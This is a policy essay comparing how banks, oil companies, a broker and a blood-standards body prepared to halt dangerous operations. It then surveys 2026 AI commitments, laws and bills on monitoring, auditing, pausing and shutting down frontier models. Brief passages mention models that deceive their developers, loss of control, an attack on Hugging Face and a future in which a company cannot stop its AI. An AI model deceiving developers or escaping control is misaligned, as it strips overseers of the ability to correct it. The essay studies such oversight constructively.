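Credit Suisse was one of the eleven banks whose plans the American agencies criticised in 2014. When it was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it down but instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it with government support. They may have been right, since closing a global bank during a panic would have been risky. But a government can spend years preparing to stop an organisation and then decide not to. None of the eight American banks that the agencies assessed in 2016 failed in 2023, so their plans remained untested.

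### Equipment that rival oil companies share

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left a BP well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers stopped the leak after 87 days with a capping stack, a set of valves that fits over a damaged well and can be closed. They had to develop and assemble much of their equipment while the oil was escaping, because nobody had a complete system ready for a leak at that depth.

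In July 2010, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would put $1 billion into a shared system for containing such leaks. They set up the Marine Well Containment Company to run it, and BP joined later. A group of mostly smaller operators made a separate arrangement with Helix, a contractor whose ships had worked on the spill.

The government had suspended most deepwater drilling after the explosion. In November it told operators that, before approving their wells, it would check whether they could obtain and deploy containment equipment. The Marine Well Containment Company had a first version of its equipment ready in February 2011, seven months after the project was announced. Later that month, regulators approved the first deepwater well of the kind they had suspended. Its operator, Noble Energy, relied on the Helix equipment.

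Sharing made sense because each company would rarely need the equipment. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a blowout in a given year, and a containment system costs $1 billion. Ten separate systems would cost $10 billion in total, while sharing one would cost each company $100 million. The chance that two or more companies would need the shared system in the same year would be about 0.4 per cent.

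In 2012 regulators ordered a full-scale drill. Shell and the containment company lowered a capping stack through nearly 7,000 feet of water, fitted it to a simulated wellhead and tested it under pressure. The drill checked whether people could find, move and attach the equipment, though it could not reproduce the force of escaping oil.

These companies were rivals with no common board, much like the frontier AI companies, yet they created a body that could act for them. They announced it before the regulator issued its November instructions, so the formal requirement cannot be the whole explanation. But drilling had already stopped, so they had strong reason to show that they could resume it safely. The equipment also helped them go back to making money, whereas a system for pausing AI might stop companies from making money.

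AI companies could share the cost of inspectors, test sets and research on verification in the same way, but each would need its own procedure for halting a training run. The calculation for the ten oil companies assumes that accidents are independent, but if several AI companies discovered the same dangerous flaw at once, they would all need the same few experts.

### A broker that could not stop its own software

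In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to the stock market to have controls that block mistaken orders, and orders above a preset financial limit, before they reach an exchange. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's software ran out of control on 1 August 2012, more than a year after the first parts of the rule took effect. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

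Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped this function when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened, the old function started running on the eighth server and kept sending orders to exchanges after customers' orders were complete.

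In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring tool depended on somebody watching it and did not show the limits. Staff had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to fix the router while it was trading and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too.

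Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it was able to build this kind of control. But it had no procedure for halting the router when the router malfunctioned.

On paper, Knight had done much of what the rule required. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls, checked that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied. They had not asked what would happen if the router failed. Later reviews had the same gap, and employees disagreed about whether some of these reviews required evaluating the controls or only confirming that they existed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying. The rule required him to certify that its controls did comply, but he did not notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake.

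The firm also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices the following Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system but never asked whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

In what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost, so it can have added little to the firm's reasons for being careful. Knight's trading also meant that some other investors got worse prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. An AI company might bear only a small part of the harm from a system it could not stop, and a fine afterwards would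 come too late to prevent that harm.

### A standards body that gave bad advice

William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey on 23 August 1984 and caught HIV from a transfusion. The blood came from a local centre that belonged to the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which wrote standards for its members and inspected them. No direct test for HIV was available until the following year, but blood banks could have used a surrogate test, which looks for something that people with a disease often have in common. The most promising one detected antibodies to hepatitis B.

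In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the association by six votes to one. The jury had found the association negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and 30 per cent responsible for damages of $1.35 million, which came to $405,000.

The AABB had faced a difficult decision. In a study by the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the hepatitis test was positive for 88 per cent of gay men with AIDS, but the CDC's experts expected it to be positive for about 5 per cent of healthy people outside the high-risk groups as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 donors have HIV and the test detects 80 of them. It would also reject about 5,000 healthy donors, or about 62 for every infected donor it catches. That might be worth it, but it could leave hospitals short of blood.

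The evidence about the danger was changing quickly too. In June 1983 the AABB and two other organisations put the risk of AIDS at about one case per million transfusion patients. A February 1984 article put it at about one reported case per 100,000, ten times as high. AIDS can take years to appear, so reported cases understated the number of infections.

The New Jersey court treated the existence of a duty as a question of fairness and public policy. Patients had to rely on others to check the blood. The AABB had sought responsibility for blood safety, and it had real power. The local centre's director called its standards "basically the Bible of the blood center", and New Jersey accepted the AABB's inspections in place of its own when it renewed licences. The court also rejected the argument that inconclusive evidence meant there was no duty, because it was enough that the AABB could have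 foreseen the harm.

Some of the most damaging evidence came from the AABB's files. Joseph Bove, who chaired its committee on diseases spread by transfusion, wrote privately that his best guess was that blood could transmit AIDS. A month later, at a meeting in January 1983, he said he was unconvinced that it could. He also wrote that the most the association could do was "buy time" before it had to start screening out high-risk donors.

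The AABB warned that liability would discourage open scientific debate. The court replied that it was not punishing the association for taking the wrong side. This distinction is weak, because the AABB failed to recommend the test largely because of the side it took. A better reason to hold it liable is that its leaders said different things in private and in public. A standards body can be honest about a danger even when it is unsure what to do.

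In her dissent, Justice Garibaldi agreed that the AABB owed patients a duty but would have held it liable only if it had acted in bad faith. No government agency had recommended the test either, and the law would have protected those agencies from a lawsuit. She feared that private bodies would stop helping to write safety rules if juries could judge them with hindsight. The majority answered that her standard would give the AABB "power without responsibility", since it met in private and its members had money at stake. Garibaldi partly accepted the point about money, so she did not want to give the association complete immunity.

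### What later courts decided

The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a very similar case, *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999). A baby had caught HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in December 1984, and the court held that the AABB owed him no duty of care in setting its standards.

The New Jersey court considered whether the AABB could foresee that transfusions might spread AIDS, while the California court considered whether it could foresee that particular precautions would reduce that risk, and found the evidence too divided. A study in San Francisco had found many positive hepatitis tests in areas with large Chinese populations and few AIDS cases, and some experts feared that people at high risk would give blood to get tested. But one expert estimated that the hepatitis test could have prevented about 21 per cent of infections from transfusions.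 The court also found no evidence that the test would have excluded the donor in this case.

In a partial dissent in *N.N.V.*, Amos objected that the majority had framed the duty so narrowly that it left open whether the AABB owed patients any duty at all. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) notes that the majority thought the AABB would not have breached a duty even if it had owed one.

California's question is a sensible way to decide whether a standards body should have recommended a particular test. But a body that never studied possible precautions would have no evidence that any of them worked, so the question is a poor way to decide whether the body had to do anything at all. A body that writes AI standards could foresee a danger before it knew which test would detect it. Its first duty would then be to look for a test and to tell people what it did not know.

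Courts have also disagreed about whether a standards body must control its members to owe the public a duty. In *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985), a New York court found that a tyre association lacked the control needed for liability, since it neither required manufacturers to use its standards nor checked whether they did. In a 1990 case about the National Spa and Pool Institute, Alabama's Supreme Court held that an association could owe the public a duty without controlling its members, which was a departure from earlier decisions, according to *Trade Association Tort Liability*.

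The same institute lost a much larger case in Washington state. In 1991 Shawn Meneely, aged 16, broke his neck when he dived from a board into a pool. The institute's standards allowed that combination of board and pool. According to the legal summary *safety standards*, a study the institute had commissioned in the early 1970s had shown that young, tall, athletic men risked serious injury from such dives. The jury held the institute responsible for $6.6 million of the $11 million in damages, and an appeal court agreed that it owed consumers a duty.

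In August 2002 the institute filed for bankruptcy to avoid defending several claims about its standards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. This gives some support to Garibaldi's fear that liability would drive such bodies away. But the institute did not revise its standard to ban the board from such pools when its own research revealed a specific danger, so its case is also a good argument for some liability. A government that wants AI standards could protect bodies from lawsuits if they publish their evidence and revise their advice promptly, and leave the others exposed.

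### What made the preparation real

| Duty | How others checked it | What the organisation could lose | Who paid for the preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for closing a bank | Two agencies reviewed each plan | Permission to grow and, eventually, parts of its business | Each bank |
| Equipment for capping a well | Regulators checked before approving a well, and held a drill | Permission to drill | Oil companies, largely through shared organisations |
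| Controls on automated orders | Mostly the broker's own reviews and certificate, before Knight's failure | Money, after the failure | Each broker |
| Care in writing blood standards | A jury, years later | Damages | The AABB and its members |

The threat of refusing permission seems to have worked best. Oil companies could not drill new deepwater wells without containment equipment, so they lost money every day until they had it. Wells Fargo could keep operating but not expand freely, and it corrected its plan within months. Knight, by contrast, could trade normally with inadequate controls until they failed.

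The bank regulators did not jointly reject any plan until 2016, and they never closed a bank for having a bad one. A government that relies on a company's AI models may be just as reluctant to stop it from training new ones. A modest penalty that officials are willing to use, such as a limit on the size of the next training run, may therefore be more effective than a severe one they would not use.

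Testing matters because people can sincerely believe a control works when it doesn't. Knight's chief executive and eight senior employees all thought the firm complied. If somebody had asked the staff to disconnect the router on an ordinary day, they would have discovered they had no procedure for it. Shared funding was useful only where one set of equipment could serve many companies, and it would not have helped Knight.

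All four examples are American, and in at least two of them the regulators acted after a disaster. The examples are better evidence about how to enforce a duty of preparation than about how to get one adopted before anything goes wrong.

### Whether these duties required a moral agent

None of these duties required anyone to show that a bank or a blood association can feel guilt. The SEC found that Knight had broken its rules "willfully", but in American securities law that means only that whoever has the duty knows what they are doing, whether or not they know they are breaking a rule. This fits Fleming's functional theory, in which an organisation can have legal duties and act through its officials without having a mind of its own.

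However, the duties required abilities that resemble two of List's three conditions for responsibility. Knight needed information about its router and enough control to stop it, and the SEC faulted it on both. The third condition, moral judgement, mattered more in the blood cases. California's courts consider "moral blame", among other factors, when deciding whether a duty exists, and the Court of Appeal found little reason to blame the AABB. The New Jersey court wrote of the AABB's self-interest and "tragically bad judgment", which suggests it thought the association was capable of weighing patients' safety properly and had failed to.

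An individualist could reply that Bove and his colleagues made those judgements, and that the association was only a convenient body to sue. The market-access rule partly meets this concern by requiring a named person to certify the controls. But when the certificate turned out to be defective, the SEC issued its order against the company alone.

*Snyder* also bears on the doubt about whether the functional theory can explain a duty that no law has yet created. No statute or regulation required the AABB to recommend the hepatitis test in 1984. Twelve years later, the court relied on fairness to hold that it had owed patients reasonable care all the same. The judges evidently thought that an organisation with the AABB's knowledge and influence should not have needed a regulator to tell it to act, though one can say that they made new law and applied it to the past.

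## What duties frontier AI companies and governments have accepted or been given

Most of the commitments frontier AI companies have made to build the capacity to restrain frontier AI are voluntary. Laws in California and the European Union mainly require the companies to assess and report dangers. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger duties, but Congress has not enacted any of them.

### The White House accord

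On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

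- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use, including whether it hacks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board, which hears from everyone above and makes sure that problems get fixed.

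In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

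Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump's phrase is fair, but the accord binds the companies only to what they promised. For example, a company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if it gave the auditor little to examine.

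The accord requires companies to build something, which most AI laws do not, but it does not expressly require them to be able to stop a training run. An auditor who checks only whether a company's existing controls work could fail to notice that one is missing, as Knight Capital's compliance staff did. The standards due in January could prevent this if they list what a company must be able to do, such as halt any training run within an hour, but each company will write its own standards.

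Each company also hires its own auditor, so Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they check applies too. The task force can ask whether companies have met their deadlines, but the accord gives it no power to penalize those that haven't. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice-chairs, leads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might therefore face legal trouble, even though the accord is voluntary.

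*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies will reduce the risks. The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

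LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others also signed ten principles for developing AI responsibly in December, after two months of negotiation that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles III. Broad principles are easier to agree to than a specific task with a deadline, and it is harder to tell when a company has broken them.

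### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic had promised to host embedded evaluators before it signed the accord. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company later moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Skilled staff are part of the capacity for restraint, so this is real preparation, although Anthropic can move them back whenever it likes.

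Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining was meant to give it time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if he was unhappy with progress in January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

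Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This will slow progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them twice as fast, they will lose only seven days, because 14 days of work with the old model equals seven with the new one.

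The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that after six more generations of models, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

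If Häggström is right about the danger, a 14-day wait is inadequate. It may still be useful as practice, because a company that can reliably enforce a 14-day rule could probably enforce a 90-day one. To enforce the wait, Anthropic has to control which people and automated systems use a new model, and for what, and the embedded evaluators could check whether it succeeds.

Amodei wants the law to impose the longer wait. His outline for federal legislation has five parts:

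1. compulsory risk assessments, including for training runs inside a company;
2. independent testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people;
5. pacing of the frontier.

The speed limit would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Without extensions, this would add at most 360 to 540 days over Häggström's six generations, or half as much if each new model doubled the speed of research. The government would also have to build the agency's capacity to judge when one model is significantly more capable than another.

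Amodei thinks that states should usually be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. The second matters for preparation because a company could then be liable for lacking a sensible safeguard that no regulator had required. The American Association of Blood Banks lost a lawsuit in New Jersey for roughly that reason.

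### How promises to pause have weakened

Companies used to make firmer promises about stopping. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

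These promises became more conditional as competition grew. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly first and to remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause. Kaplan argued that it made little sense for one company to make such commitments while its competitors raced ahead.

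Anthropic now says it expects it would pause if others near the frontier verifiably did too. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's June call for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. The six-week November delay is modest evidence against his view, since Anthropic gave up some of its lead, but it falls far short of the pause Anthropic once promised.

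Kaplan's reason for refusing to pause alone is respectable. It also gives Anthropic a particular reason to help build verification, because a company that withdraws a promise on the grounds that rivals might overtake it should work on whatever would let it make the promise again.

### What California requires

In 2024 California nearly required AI developers to build the capacity to shut down their largest models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly, including the training run and any copies under the developer's control, and to write down when it would do so. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers.

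The bill also required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting. These are reasonable complaints about which models the bill covered, but weak arguments against requiring developers of very large models to know how to switch them off.

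A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and how they would respond to a serious incident. They must follow the framework and may not mislead the public about it. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report certain dangers, but it does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit.

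A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as critical only if it kills or injures someone. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might have to be reported, but only under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

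SB 53 makes some promises enforceable. If a company's framework commits it to pause in certain circumstances and it carries on, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty alone would not deter it. The company could also revise its framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. Because companies can be penalized for breaking their commitments, their lawyers have a reason to keep the frameworks vague.

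Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, thinks that how California carries out the law will matter for the rest of the country and the world. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other governments are converging on an approach in which developers write and publish safety frameworks. Publication helps outsiders notice when a company has no plan for stopping. No AI company yet has to show that its plan works, in the way the oil companies did when they lowered a capping stack onto a simulated well.

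### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer pays for all this work. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

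The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

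CEN and CENELEC's delayed standards mainly support the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and do not detail the rules for frontier models. Until Europe has standards for general-purpose models, developers can rely on a code of practice that independent experts finished in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code contains something close to a duty to pause. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must set out beforehand how they will decide this and usually bring in outside evaluators. The company still makes the judgement, but the Commission can now question it. This is probably the strongest commitment to restraint currently backed by a regulator.

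The Commission can keep a dangerous model away from European customers more easily than it can stop anyone from making one, because its powers mostly concern models that companies offer in Europe. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could intervene while a company in California was still training a model.

### The export-control order

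The US government can make a company withdraw a model without any law written for AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The order required Anthropic to stop serving models, not to build anything. Anthropic could comply at once because any company that runs a model on its own computers can stop serving it, and any customer could easily check that the models had gone. A company could not comply at once with an order to halt a secret training run, and compliance would not be easy to check. The government would also need evaluators and access to data centres to know when to issue such an order.

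An order like this also applies to only one company at a time. Anthropic lost sales while its rivals kept selling. That may be fair if one company's model is unusually dangerous, but it is a poor way to slow frontier AI development as a whole. Such an order also gives other companies little idea of what they should prepare, because they learn where the limit is only when somebody crosses it.

### The bills before Congress

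*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would replace this improvised system with a permanent regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
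| What it adds to evaluation | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Binding safety standards, limits on growth in capabilities, and liability for models' unintended actions |
| Who would do the testing | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside each company |
| Who could stop a model | The government | The government, including by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, including through emergency halting orders |

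The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since it was drafted in June. The June draft would have let federally licensed auditors inspect developers and set penalties of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would also have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years. The bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July was narrower. It would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment but would have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reports, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the July bill. Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

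The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill would give developers a strong reason to prepare, because refusing permission worked well on the oil companies. But approval at release would come too late to prevent incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

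The SAFE AI Act would reach further into development by having government evaluators test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and keep limits on how fast capabilities or inputs such as computing power grow, and could also require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to requiring someone to build the capacity for pacing, because nobody can enforce a limit on growth without first measuring it.

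The bill's main weakness is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is within Barnett's range, training a given model would by then take about a fiftieth of the computing power it takes now.

The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but the embedded government evaluators who are supposed to know when to use that power might not be in place for more than a year. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely on the centre's existing staff, outside groups such as METR, and the companies. Congress could shorten the gap by funding the evaluators now and phasing in the duties.

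Funding is likely to determine how much of any of these bills would work. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the centre, which is about what Anthropic took in every 11 hours in the third quarter. Independent verifiers would probably cost taxpayers less, because developers could pay them, but they would need protection from those developers. Embedded government staff would be more independent as long as Congress kept funding them.

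Some legislators want simpler rules. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a bill requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, an idea close to the one Newsom vetoed. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence outright. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators from both parties expected no legislation to advance. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

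The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. The new Democratic majorities may improve the prospects for legislation, but the president has opposed new AI rules and can veto them.

### The work that nobody has been given

Companies and governments have accepted, or might soon be given, responsibility for most of the work inside AI companies. Much of the work on chips, and nearly all the work between countries, is nobody's responsibility.

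| Capacity | Who has the task in December 2026 | Who would get it under a current proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for stopping a training run | Nobody has a clear legal duty; some companies have promised to stop in certain cases | Developers, under Kennedy's proposal for a shutdown mechanism |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by promise | The government, under the SAFE AI Act |
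| Disclosure of compute use | Anthropic publishes some figures; EU law requires records of the compute used in training | Developers, if the regulator limits their inputs under the SAFE AI Act |
| Tests and danger thresholds | Developers, under the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the accord | The new regulator and its evaluators |
| Shared measures of progress | The accord's signatories, who promised to meet regularly about standards | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under the SAFE AI Act |
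| Counting and inspecting chips | Nobody, apart from export enforcement | Nobody |
| Location checks on chips | Nobody | Exporters, under the Chip Security Act |
| Equipment that tells training from ordinary use | Nobody | Nobody |
| Legal power to stop training | No American official has a clear, general power | The Commerce Secretary, under the SAFE AI Act |
| Checks that rival countries are complying | Nobody | Nobody |

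Nvidia is the only signatory of the accord whose main business is selling AI chips, but the four layers concern AI models. The accord therefore does not commit Nvidia to what it is best placed to do, which is to help outsiders locate its chips. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that Amodei supports, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad, but it would not cover chips in American data centres, where most frontier training takes place.

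A dispute in Congress shows why someone other than the seller should count chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that he "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this at a hearing in December, amid allegations that chips had gone to China through Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. An independent register of chips would have let senators check his count.

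No one is clearly responsible for developing equipment that distinguishes training from ordinary use, either. Chip makers could design it, but they have no customers until a government requires it, and a government may hesitate to require equipment that does not work yet. Public funding for prototypes would break this deadlock without committing anyone to a pause.

The US and China have begun to talk, and Amodei praises the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let each government warn the other about an accident, but an inspector would still have to visit a data centre to find out whether its owners had stopped training.
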